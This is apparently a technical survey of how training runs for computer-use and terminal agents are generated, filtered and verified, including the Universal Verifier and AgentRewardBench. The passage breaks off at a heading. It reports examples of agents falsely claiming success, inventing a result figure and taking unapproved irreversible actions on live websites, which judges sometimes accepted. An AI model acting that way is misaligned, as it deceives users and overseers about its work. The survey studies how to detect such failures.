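Running a planned sequence proves only that the actions are possible, so someone still has to check that the request written afterwards asks for exactly those actions.

If an agent attempts the task instead, a failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be impossible or just difficult. The teacher in *Terminal-Universe* passed 72.3% of tasks set in one workspace but only 49.2% of those that required work across two. Dropping every task the teacher fails would remove about half of the harder set, including tasks that a better agent could do.

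### What the filters leave behind

Filters also change the mix of tasks. Xu and colleagues removed servers that need credentials, so *Toucan* has no tasks in Notion or GitHub, which many people use every day. Xia and colleagues removed such servers too. Awadallah and colleagues don't let the agent create accounts or post on forums on live websites. They built the imitation sites partly to restore excluded activities such as sending email.

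Filtering by quality score can exclude tasks in less obvious ways. Under the *Toucan* prompt, a task scores low on stability if its answer depends on live data or location, and low on verifiability if its answer is free-form and needs human judgement. If *Tool-Genesis* uses similar definitions, its threshold removes many questions about current prices or the weather, and many open-ended writing tasks.

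A judge that reads one task at a time can't detect near-duplicates. Xu and colleagues wrote variations of their tasks that kept the target tools but changed the persona and setting or added constraints. Adding these to the training data barely changed the score on one benchmark (64.6%, compared with 64.7% without them) and raised two scores on another by 0.5 and 2.1 points. Sun and colleagues had a model expand 15 subject areas into 300 and discarded repeated names, but this rule would keep both "hotel_booking" and "hotel_reservations". Xia and colleagues go further by penalising repeated combinations of tools and keeping only one server when several have very similar descriptions.

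Models may also reproduce benchmark tasks they saw in training. Wu and colleagues leave out sources derived from their main test, Terminal-Bench, and search the training data for any 13 consecutive words or tokens that also appear in the test. This search finds copied text but not paraphrases, so it could miss a task like the auto-save example.

Most published measures of diversity count topics. In the passages that GEM uses, for example, 22.4% of tasks involve customer support and 15.5% involve research and data. Such counts don't show whether the variety helps a student. Wu and colleagues tested this by doubling a set of 17,558 workspaces, each with one task and one run, in three ways. The original set gave a score of 53.2%. Adding new workspaces raised it to 56.0%, while adding a second task in each workspace gave 53.8% and adding a second run of each task gave 53.9%. Scores vary by two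 to four points between test runs, so the advantage of new workspaces is uncertain, but adding a second task to each workspace helped no more than repeating the first.

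## Preparing environments and running agents in batches

A student model may learn more from a new workspace than from a second task in an old one, but someone has to build the new one. Developers can prepare a few documents by hand, send the agent to live websites, build copies of websites and applications, or package open-source code so that it runs in isolation.

### Four kinds of environment

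| Environment | Realism | Cost | Safety | Checking success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared template | Real application, staged file | One document serves many tasks | Safe in a sandbox | A program can read the saved file |
| Live website | Fully real, but mostly without logins | Nothing to build, but many runs fail | Actions can affect real people and companies | Mostly from screenshots, because the site's database is out of reach |
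| Synthetic copy | Depends on how much the builders copied | From a few dollars of model calls to several rounds of human review | Safe, because the data is invented | A program can compare the database before and after |
| Container with open-source code | Real code and tools, but invented tasks | Most attempts to build one fail | Safe if the container is isolated | Tests can inspect the resulting files |

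The templates in GUI-360° suit programs that work on one file at a time. A shopping site has stock, prices and accounts that change constantly, and the agent's developers control none of them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, point out that logins, rate limits and changing content make it impossible to put a live site into a chosen state, inspect it or reset it. Many sites also block automated browsers. *Fara-7B* shows how much this costs:

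| Tasks on live websites | Attempts ending in an error | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring sites from a large web index | 54% | 43% |
| Restaurant bookings and orders | 63% | 31% |
| Buying one item | 75% | 9% |
| Buying one item, hosted browser | 55% | 35% |
| Flights | 84% | 3% |
| Flights, hosted browser | 78% | 11% |

A hosted browser runs on the servers of a company that specialises in keeping browser sessions working. Switching to a hosted browser nearly quadrupled the yield for both shopping and flights, without any change to the agent.

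For command-line work, developers can use containers, which are isolated packages that hold a program together with the files and libraries it needs. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalTraj, a pipeline that builds containers from public code repositories. Starting with 899,741 repositories, the pipeline used a model to score every code file from 0 to 1 for completeness and whether it would run, then dropped repositories with an average below 0.2. About one in six of the remaining 196,051 produced a working container, compared with 9% of randomly chosen repositories with build instructions.

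A model then read the scripts and documentation in each repository, inferred what a user might have wanted from them, and wrote a task along with tests of the final state. The tests check, for example, whether a particular file exists, regardless of how the agent created it. The 32,325 containers yielded 1,030,695 tasks but only 50,733 accepted runs, or about one for every twenty tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rate to hard tasks and strict tests, but a model wrote both, so some tasks may be impossible and some tests faulty.

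### Building copies of applications

The six imitation sites that Awadallah and colleagues built are working applications for email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling.

To copy an application, people first use the real one while a program records them. A coding agent then uses the recordings to write a specification and build the copy, including the front end that the user sees, the back end that handles requests, the database, and a script that fills the database with an invented person's data. The email application, for instance, contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with calendar invitations and project threads that are consistent with each other. The first version usually has missing features and buttons that do nothing. People review it and the coding agent corrects it, usually for three to five rounds, until the copy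 behaves like the application in the recordings.

On new tasks in these six applications, the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model succeeded 71.8% of the time, close to its teacher's 79.4%. Its predecessor, trained only on the open web, succeeded 18.8% of the time. The new environments probably account for only part of the improvement, because the developers had trained the older model to stop before irreversible steps such as sending an email.

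A model could still succeed inside a copy by learning quirks that the live site doesn't share. To test this, Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four more sites: Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained one model on a small amount of data from unrelated sites and another on the same data plus runs from the four copies, then tested both on the live sites. Adding the runs from the copies raised the success rate from 73.4% to 83.4%. These scores are consistent with a test of about 150 tasks, so the gain would be about 15 tasks. Success rates rose on all four sites, by 5 points on Allrecipes and by 10 to 14 on the others.

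This is good evidence that skills carry over from a copy to the original, but weaker evidence of how much the copies themselves contributed, since the second model also had more training data. Training a third model with the same amount of extra data from other sites would have separated the two effects.

Other groups have removed the human reviewers. In *CUA-Gym*, one model plans each application, another writes it, and a third tries every button and reports what doesn't work. This produced 94 web applications. Developers can load different data into the same application, so the same mail program can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their copies leave out login procedures, network delays, connections to other services and rare server faults. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 182 applications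 in a similar way, and test tasks in them passed 91.5% of the time on average.

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automatically copied 244 real websites. Model calls averaged $2.63 per site across the 84 sites with cost records, excluding calls without a recorded price and the cost of running browsers. The model that built the sites was lenient when checking its own work, passing it in 219 of 229 cases. A separate verifier found faults in 39 of the 229 cases, including at least 29 that the builder had passed, although the two may not always have checked the same version.

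A copy can also look right without working properly. Human judges compared 14 pages from *WebAnything* with versions from WebHarbor, a project in which people help build the copies. They found the automatic copies closer to the original in 12 cases and tied in the other two. But the automatic copies passed only 19 of 30 tests of what a user could do on the site, while WebHarbor's passed 23. Xie and colleagues also note that a publicly accessible site's text, images and branding may be under copyright, which may prevent developers from publishing environments that copy it accurately.

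It isn't clear whether to build many environments or collect more runs in a few. Awadallah and colleagues say that diversity matters more than volume and cite *CUA-Gym*, but its results don't clearly support this. With 3,000 runs in total, going from 10 environments to 80 improved performance modestly, while doubling the runs to 6,000 across the 80 environments improved it substantially more. Wang and colleagues didn't try 6,000 runs in 10 environments, so volume may help only when there is enough variety. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) uses both imitation web services and real desktop programs filled with realistic files.

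### The batch loop

Once the environments exist, a program runs the tasks in bulk. For each task in the expenses workbook, it would:

1. Load a fresh copy of the workbook.
2. Check the preconditions, such as whether the Summary sheet exists and Excel has finished opening.
3. Run the agent until it finishes or reaches a limit on steps or time.
4. Save the screen and other state before and after every action.
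5. Close Excel and discard everything the agent changed.

The precondition check can include a full trial run. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generated tasks in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning program, then ran GPT-5 once in each new environment. If the run crashed or returned no usable score, the pipeline picked at random between repairing the code using the error message and rewriting it from scratch. Repair alone tended to get stuck on a bad design, while starting over every time threw away useful work. Of 914 candidate environments, 555 eventually ran. GPT-5 didn't have to do well in the trial run, so this check didn't exclude hard tasks.

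If the reset fails, one run affects the next. Suppose the program reuses the expenses workbook with the filter still on, and the next task is to count the payments. The agent may answer 3 instead of 40, and a judge looking at the same screen may accept it. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents, requires every environment to have a reset because results can otherwise depend on the order of the tasks.

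Runs that overlap in time can also interfere with each other. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) gives the example of two agents using the same shopping site. They can share the web server to save memory, but each needs its own database state, login session, cache and browser profile. Otherwise one agent may find the other's products in its cart.

Sometimes the environment crashes. Restarting a long run is expensive, so developers may want to repeat the logged actions and continue from there. *Belayer* (2026) warns that this can duplicate the actions' effects. If the agent had already added a payment to the workbook, repeating that action would add it a second time. Belayer instead restores the files, the running programs and the model's conversation to their state at the same moment.

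Infrastructure faults are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of the original trials because of infrastructure errors. It kept the runs that had timed out and graded whatever state they left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that nearly full disks slowed the sandboxes so much that timeouts made 6% to 7% of runs invalid. Wrong system settings also made some verifiers return wrong verdicts.

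A developer who keeps failed runs for training needs to know which failures the agent caused. *OpenWebRL* (2026) records why each run ended, along with the server's memory use and response times. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) drops runs that ended because of a server fault instead of scoring them as failures. This method can't always separate server faults from failures the agent caused, because an agent that runs its own code can also crash the server.

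Logging faults are harder to notice because the agent may still have completed the task. If the log is missing the step in which the agent saves the workbook, the saved file is still correct and a state check accepts the run. The student then learns to finish without saving. *ClawGym II* (2026) reduces this risk by waiting until no more log records arrive before it assembles a run. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) records every call on the server, so an agent gets no credit for an action it described but never performed.

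### Choosing a teacher and the number of attempts

A stronger teacher produces more usable runs from the same tasks. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues replaced several cooperating agents with a single agent built on GPT-5.4. Success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, rose from 67% to 83%. The model and the design changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

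*Fara-7B* measures some of these effects separately. Its developers improved their original team of agents one change at a time and raised success on another web benchmark from 33% to 60%. Stronger models accounted for 13 of the 27 percentage points. The rest came from letting the agents see their full history, retrying after environment errors and using hosted browsers.

A good teacher must also solve tasks in ways the student can imitate. On some travel sites, a strong model can skip the search form by writing a long web address that already contains the destination, dates and price limit. Awadallah and colleagues forbid this because smaller models have trouble writing such addresses and the run would contain few clicks to learn from. They also give the teacher nearly the same actions as the student. These restrictions probably make some tasks harder for the teacher, but the accepted runs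 are more useful.

Developers can also attempt each task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, four attempts give a 34% chance of at least one success and 20 give 88%. In TerminalTraj, Wu and colleagues stopped at four attempts because the benefit levelled off there. Real attempts are not independent, because a model often repeats its own misunderstandings. It helps to switch models between attempts, as in GUI-360°. Every retry also gives the verifier another chance to accept a failed run.

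*ML-AutoResearch* aimed for 256 attempts at each of its 555 tasks, or about 142,000 runs. It collected about 34,000, an average of 61 per task. Cai and colleagues mention evaluator timeouts, competition for the file system and unstable containers as reasons for the shortfall. GPT-5 consistently improved the starting program on 175 tasks and sometimes improved it on 185. It never did so on the other 195, including 72 where it produced no valid solution. Repetition is most useful for the 185 tasks with mixed results, where a single attempt could easily have missed a success.

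Filtering reduced the 34,000 runs to 17,000. One filter compares each run's score with the average for the same task, so it can keep a relatively good run on a task that GPT-5 never really solved. Another requires the run to beat the starting program. The teacher doesn't have to be the strongest model available, since runs from the open model Qwen3-32B also improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter students.

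### Simulated users and real side effects

Some tasks can't continue without input from the user. In Fara-1.5's pipeline, a second model simulates the user. If the agent requests a missing detail, such as a preferred departure time, the simulator makes one up. When the agent reports that the task is finished, the simulator can accept the result or add a request, such as checking whether another shop sells the same headphones. Most of the multi-turn training data comes from these added requests.

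On a live website, the simulator's answers can cause real harm. If the agent asks "Shall I submit the booking?" and the simulator says yes, a real hotel may receive a booking from a person who doesn't exist. Another model therefore checks each question before the simulator can answer. It allows questions about filters, sorting and preferences. If the question concerns a real login, purchase, message, public post, account, subscription or final booking step, the checking model stops the run, which the pipeline then discards.

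The gate checks only the agent's questions, so an agent that submits the booking without asking never triggers it. The pipeline therefore also forbids irreversible actions on live sites and has a verifier reject runs that took them without approval. But the verifier rejects a run only after the hotel has received the booking. The synthetic applications avoid this problem because the agent can send an email to an invented colleague and the reset removes it.

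### What an accepted run costs

The figure of about $1 per run for *Fara-7B* is estimated from the tokens used in 600 runs, which averaged 19 steps. The estimate is $0.59 per run with o4-mini, $1.08 with o3 and $1.00 with GPT-5, of which the model verifiers account for only 2 to 5 cents. It is unclear whether these figures include rejected attempts. If every attempt costs $1 and the verifiers accept 43%, each accepted run costs $2.33. For flight tasks without a hosted browser, where they accept 3%, each costs about $33. These are probably overestimates, since many failed attempts end early and the average training run had only 7 steps.

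Published yields need the same care. *Search Agent SFT Data* (Nathawani) describes how NVIDIA produced runs of an agent searching the web. The pipeline followed 50,000 random chains of facts through Wikidata, a public database, and had a model turn them into riddles. About 37,000 chains were usable, 24,000 became valid questions, and these led to about 7,000 runs, a yield of 14% from the original 50,000 chains.

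But 6,974 is the number of runs that reached a final answer, correct or not. In a sample of 657 unfiltered runs, only 27.5% matched the reference answer. If that rate held for all 6,974, about 1,900 would be correct, less than 4% of the original chains. Nathawani says that later steps selected correct runs, yet also says the finished dataset has about 7,000. Some of the mismatches occur because the reference answer is wrong. One riddle asks about the headquarters of U.S. Steel's owner, and the outdated database lists the United States, although the owner is now Japanese.

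Suppose a developer budgets $2,000 for environments and 2 cents for each of 10,000 proposed tasks. A filter keeps 8,000 of the tasks. Each attempt at a task costs $1, including 5 cents for a judge, and one in ten attempts crashes. The developer then retries every task that has no accepted run. The second round has a lower acceptance rate because the easier tasks are already done.

| | First round | Second round |
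|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 8,000 | 5,120 |
| Runs that finish | 7,200 | 4,608 |
| Share of finished runs accepted | 40% | 25% |
| Accepted runs | 2,880 | 1,152 |
| Cost of attempts | $8,000 | $5,120 |
| Attempt cost per accepted run | $2.78 | $4.44 |

The total is $15,320 for 4,032 accepted runs, or $3.80 each, although no single attempt cost more than a dollar. The second round costs more per run, but it supplies harder tasks that the dataset would otherwise lack. A teacher that costs twice as much would match the second round's price if the judge accepted half of its finished runs.

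The language model judge accounts for about $590 of the total cost of 11,808 finished runs. People would need 984 hours to check those runs at five minutes each.

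## Deciding whether a run succeeded

An agent's reasoning text and final report are its own account of the run. Saved files, web pages and databases provide evidence that doesn't depend on that account. Verifiers differ mainly in how much of this evidence they use.

| Verifier | When developers can use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Program that tests the final state | They can read the state and write a check for each task | Anything the check doesn't cover, and valid solutions its author didn't expect |
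| Comparison with a reference answer | The task is a question with one stable answer | Changes the agent made along the way, and errors in the reference |
| Judge shown the database difference | They control the database | Anything outside the database, such as what the agent told the user |
| Judge reading the transcript and screenshots | Any recorded run | Anything that never appeared on the screen |
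| Judge that can inspect the environment | The environment still exists, or a program can restore it | Evidence the judge doesn't look for or misreads |

### Checking the final state

A program test always gives the same result for the same final state, whatever the agent reports. For the expenses workbook, a short script could open the saved file and compare cell B1 with the correct total. The script would miss the filter that the agent left on unless its author had included a check for it.

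The author also has to decide what the instruction means. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must find all files with duplicate content and move them to a folder called "duplicates". One agent moved the extra copies and left one copy of each file in place. The checking script counts this as a failure because it requires every copy to be moved. The script follows the wording, but a user who wanted to tidy a folder might well have preferred the agent's version. Shi and colleagues also warn that scripts for office tasks can mislabel unusual cases, so they checked all the runs on those tasks by hand.

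If the task is a question, developers can store the answer in advance. When Awadallah and colleagues create a task for their imitation websites, they record either the answer or a database query that produces it, then compare the answer with the agent's final response. This comparison ignores the agent's other actions, so an agent could report the right date for a meeting after accidentally deleting another meeting. Many questions also have more than one correct answer. One task in *AJ-Bench* asks for three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States in 2024, and any three qualifying films are correct.

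For tasks that change data, Awadallah and colleagues copy the database before and after the run, and a program lists every row that differs. A judge then decides whether those rows show the intended change and nothing else. If the task is to move a meeting to Thursday, the list should contain one row with a new date. If the agent also deleted a meeting on Monday, the list will have a second row, but a screenshot of Thursday's calendar would still look correct. The judge still has to interpret the request, but it has far less to read and can't miss a change because it happened off screen. Awadallah and colleagues report fewer wrong labels from this judge than from the one they use on live websites, which is one reason they prefer an imitation site whenever a task can be set there.

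### Judging from the record

On a live website, developers usually have only the record of the run to judge whether it succeeded. WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, comes with a judge that receives the agent's final answer and the screenshots, or only the last 30 if there are too many, but not the list of actions. WebJudge, the judge for Online-Mind2Web, does not use the final answer because the agent may have made it up. It extracts the key points of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and uses the highest-rated screenshots and the full list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded.

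Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that such judges may overlook the screenshot that matters when given dozens from a long run at once, and may not receive it at all when given only a few. Their verifier, described below, selects screenshots separately for each requirement of the task.

### Letting the judge inspect the environment

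A judge with tools can open the saved file, query the database or visit the page that the agent cited. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent gives 9 August 2025 as the release date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools can't confirm the date, but one with a browser opens the page, finds 19 September and rejects the answer.

*AJ-Bench* tests how much such tools help. It has 516 runs on 155 tasks, which cover web search, files and databases, and office programs. For all tasks except web search, a program repeats the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state, and the judge explores from there. For the office tasks, Shi and colleagues deliberately included long successes and short failures, so a judge can't score well just by marking short runs as successes.

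They score each judge by F1, which combines the precision P of the filter (the share of accepted runs that really succeeded) with its recall R (the share of successful runs it accepts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score as a judge from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools overtook it and GPT-5-mini came close.

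The average hides large differences between kinds of task. Each cell below gives the error rate without tools and then with them.

| Runs | GPT-5-mini, false positives | GPT-5-mini, false negatives | DeepSeek, false positives | DeepSeek, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Excel | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |
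| PowerPoint | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |

With tools, the judges caught many Excel failures that they had previously accepted. In PowerPoint, tools mainly helped them recognise successes. On file tasks, DeepSeek accepted about half of the failed runs even with tools, so it would be a poor filter for training data. These error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of 62. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 60 without tools and 68 with them.

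Most of DeepSeek's errors on files happened after it had looked at the environment. It misread what a tool returned in 56% of them and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. More reasoning didn't reliably help: GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. But allowing the judge more rounds of inspection raised scores on all four kinds of task where Shi and colleagues tried it.

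*AJ-Bench* gives judges fairly good conditions for inspection, because Shi and colleagues left out office tasks whose final state they couldn't reproduce and searches for facts that change quickly. On a live shopping site, by contrast, the price may have changed by the time the judge opens the page. The labels for 27 of the search runs come from a vote of six models rather than from people. One of the six, GPT-5, was also one of the judges under test.

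*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a similar judge for tasks that come without a checking program. For each unresolved requirement, the judge chooses whether to investigate through the graphical interface or by running code.

### Combining checks in Toucan and Fara-1.5

Developers often filter runs with simple rules before a judge scores them. In *Toucan*, Xu and colleagues discard runs that never started, couldn't reach the tool server, made no tool calls, received failed tool responses, or contained local file paths. A program then calculates the share of required tools the agent used and checks whether it used them in the expected order. Finally, GPT-OSS-120B reads the conversation, including the tools' replies, and scores completeness and conciseness from 1 to 5.

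The full dataset keeps some low-scoring runs along with their scores, such as the policy-document run that scored 2 for completeness. For training, Xu and colleagues selected only runs that scored at least 4 for completeness and conciseness, where the task scored 5 for quality and realism and the agent used every required tool. After rebalancing the mix of tasks, they trained on 119,300 runs, about 8% of the dataset.

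The rules and the judge catch different faults. If an agent claims to have added a footnote but never called the footnote tool, the share of required tools it called will reveal the omission. The judge may detect when an agent calls every tool but ignores the results. Neither check will catch an edit to the wrong paragraph unless the tool's response shows it. The rules can also exclude useful runs. A run that solves the task with a different tool fails the coverage test, and discarding runs with failed tool responses removes examples of an agent recovering from an error.

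It is unclear how accurate the completeness scores are. Xu and colleagues compared ratings with human ratings on 50 samples, but they tested the prompt for rating tasks, not the one for rating runs.

Fara-1.5 uses a separate judge to check efficiency. The judge looks for loops and unnecessary actions, rates each run from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 4. A student trained on wasteful runs could learn to succeed slowly, at a higher cost to its users. But Awadallah and colleagues count repeated checks of the page as wasteful, and an agent uses some of those checks to find its own mistakes. A strict efficiency filter might therefore teach a student to check less.

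On the imitation sites, the database difference or the stored answer determines whether a run succeeded. On live websites, a run needs a score of at least 0.8 from a judge called the Universal Verifier.

### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published the Universal Verifier in April 2026. One of their examples is a run in which the user wants the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and asks the agent to buy it on Amazon. The verifier works in six main steps:

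1. A model writes a rubric, or list of scored criteria, from the task alone. Here the agent has to identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the last step that needs the user's approval.
2. A model rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion. In this run, the tenth screenshot gets 10 points for identifying the product, and the last one gets 10 for the purchase.
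3. For each criterion, a program selects the few most relevant screenshots, and a model notes what each of them shows.
4. A model that has already scored the rubric from the agent's actions and text now scores it again with the screenshot evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. The agent loses a point here for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
5. A separate pass looks for side effects that no rubric could list in advance. In another run, the user only wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart.
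6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The rubric is written first and scored in a separate model call because, in early versions that did both in one call, the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Scoring with and without screenshots helps expose invented claims. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the page the agent had read gave 2.8%. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls.

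The fourth and fifth steps produce the process score, which measures how well the agent worked:

r = Σᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion i, and mᵢ is the maximum. Both sums cover only the criteria that apply. In one task, the user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct round-trip AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or to be told if there are no such flights. The rubric gives up to 2 points for searching correctly, 7 for establishing whether there are direct flights and 4 for reporting the seat price. The agent earned 2, 7 and 1, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would have been left out of both sums, and the score would have been 9/9.

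This run scores only slightly below Fara-1.5's threshold of 0.8, even though the agent largely failed to supply the one fact the user wanted. If the model that wrote the rubric had made the price worth 3 points instead of 4, the same run would have scored 10/12, or 0.83, and passed.

### Why process and outcome are separate

The sixth step gives the outcome as yes or no. Process and outcome can differ because a website can stop an agent that has done everything right. If the agent finds the correct product, meets a login page and reports the problem clearly, it can get full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the user doesn't have the product. With a single score, the verifier would have to either penalize the agent for the login page or count the task as done. Rosset and colleagues don't deduct process points for login pages, sold-out products or closed businesses, but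 they do for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt.

A run in which the agent is blocked and honestly says so can be a good training example. But some runs with wrong answers also get high process scores, and a threshold of 0.8 doesn't separate them from the blocked runs. On one benchmark of live websites, Fara-1.5's teacher met the same process threshold on 79.6% of tasks and achieved outcome success on 57.4%. If its training runs are similar, more than a quarter of those that pass the check on live sites don't achieve the user's goal, according to this verifier.

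### Invented criteria and cascading penalties

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. Earlier rubrics often included criteria that the user had never asked for. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its artists on Spotify. The old rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9, which counted as a failure. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

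Another fault was penalising one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and give the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. A poorly designed rubric would deduct points for the name and again for the net worth. The improved rubric deducts points only for the name, because the agent did report the net worth of the person it had chosen. The outcome is still a failure because the final answer is wrong.

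### Testing it against people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of Fara-7B runs with human labels, which they published as CUAVerifierBench. Members of the team labelled the first set of 140 runs. Outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the second set of 106, and a Browserbase employee co-wrote the paper. The table gives error rates for judging the outcome, including tests in which the older judges ran on the same model as the Universal Verifier.

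| Judge | Model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

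The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failed runs than the older judges, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. This is often a reasonable trade-off for training data, since replacing a rejected run takes one more attempt.

A stronger model made the older judges stricter. On the first set, their false positive rates fell to 0.10 and 0.07, but they then rejected about half of the successful runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the model, but their other experiments suggest that both matter. When GPT-4o ran the entire Universal Verifier on the first set, the false positive rate was 0.36, which is better than the 0.45 of WebVoyager's judge with the same model but still far from zero. The choice of model also shifts the balance between false positives and false negatives. With rubrics written by GPT-5.2, scoring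 by GPT-5.2 gave no false positives and 28% false negatives, while scoring by GPT-5.1 gave 12% false positives and 14% false negatives.

The result on the first set probably overstates how well the verifier works, because its main designer improved it over 32 experiments by measuring agreement with that set's labels. The second set is a better test, but the verifier may have influenced its labels. The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict with its reasons and could revise their labels. The rates in the table use the final labels. Against the initial labels, the verifier's false negative rate was 0.62.

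The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 33 of them to agree with the verifier. They may have deferred to it, but some of the changes were clearly justified. In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and the annotator at first accepted its choice, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict would have revealed how often they deferred.

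The difference affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The verifier's κ with the later labels was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. With the earlier labels, it was only 0.39.

Even when the false positive rate is low, a large share of the accepted runs can be failures. The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. The verifier would accept about 12 of these and about 7 of the 89 failures, so more than a third of the accepted runs would be failures. Fara-1.5's stronger teacher succeeds more often, which should lower this share, but its mistakes may be harder to spot than Fara-7B's.

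### Having an agent design the verifier

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could do the designer's work. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, their design principles and the program's code without its roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. The agent had to write new prompts that raised κ on the 140 runs, and the system undid any change that increased false positives. A second agent checked that the prompts didn't contain memorised test cases.

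The agent reached a κ of around 0.55 in about a day, while the human designer had reached about 0.7 in three weeks. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened the wording for individual failures. The designer looked at many wrongly rejected runs and drew general rules from them, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones. A newer model might do better.

When the agent started from the designer's finished prompts, it improved on them. Its most useful change was to pass the process score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, the verifier had to name a specific critical problem before rejecting the run.

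Some of the measured gains may be due to chance, because κ varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across repeated runs of the same prompts. The system rejected one set of changes because κ fell, then accepted the same changes two experiments later, after the agent had measured how much κ varied when the prompts stayed the same.

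## How model judges misread agent runs

Many judges are much simpler than the Universal Verifier. A single model reads the record and gives a verdict. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared the verdicts of twelve judges, most of them this simple, with human verdicts. They collected 1,302 runs in which four agents shopped, posted on forums, searched the web and updated records in office software. For every run, an expert on web agents decided whether it had succeeded. The table shows some of the results.

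| Verifier | Evidence about the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text outline | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text outline | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | Summary of changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own programs | Depends on the task | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The benchmarks' own checking programs had better precision but rejected 44% of the successful runs. For example, if an agent names the right national park in a full sentence, a program that requires the name alone rejects the answer. Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On one set of tasks, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 33%, but the checking programs and the GPT-4o judge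 both put Qwen2.5-VL slightly ahead.

Lù and colleagues also varied the evidence that a GPT-4o mini judge received. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with only the agent's reasoning and actions. The judge apparently based its verdicts mostly on the agent's own account.

Two of their examples of wrong acceptances fit this explanation. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A third example is different. The agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and told the user so, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The agent's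 report was accurate, and the judge overlooked a detail of the instruction.

### Newer judges are stricter

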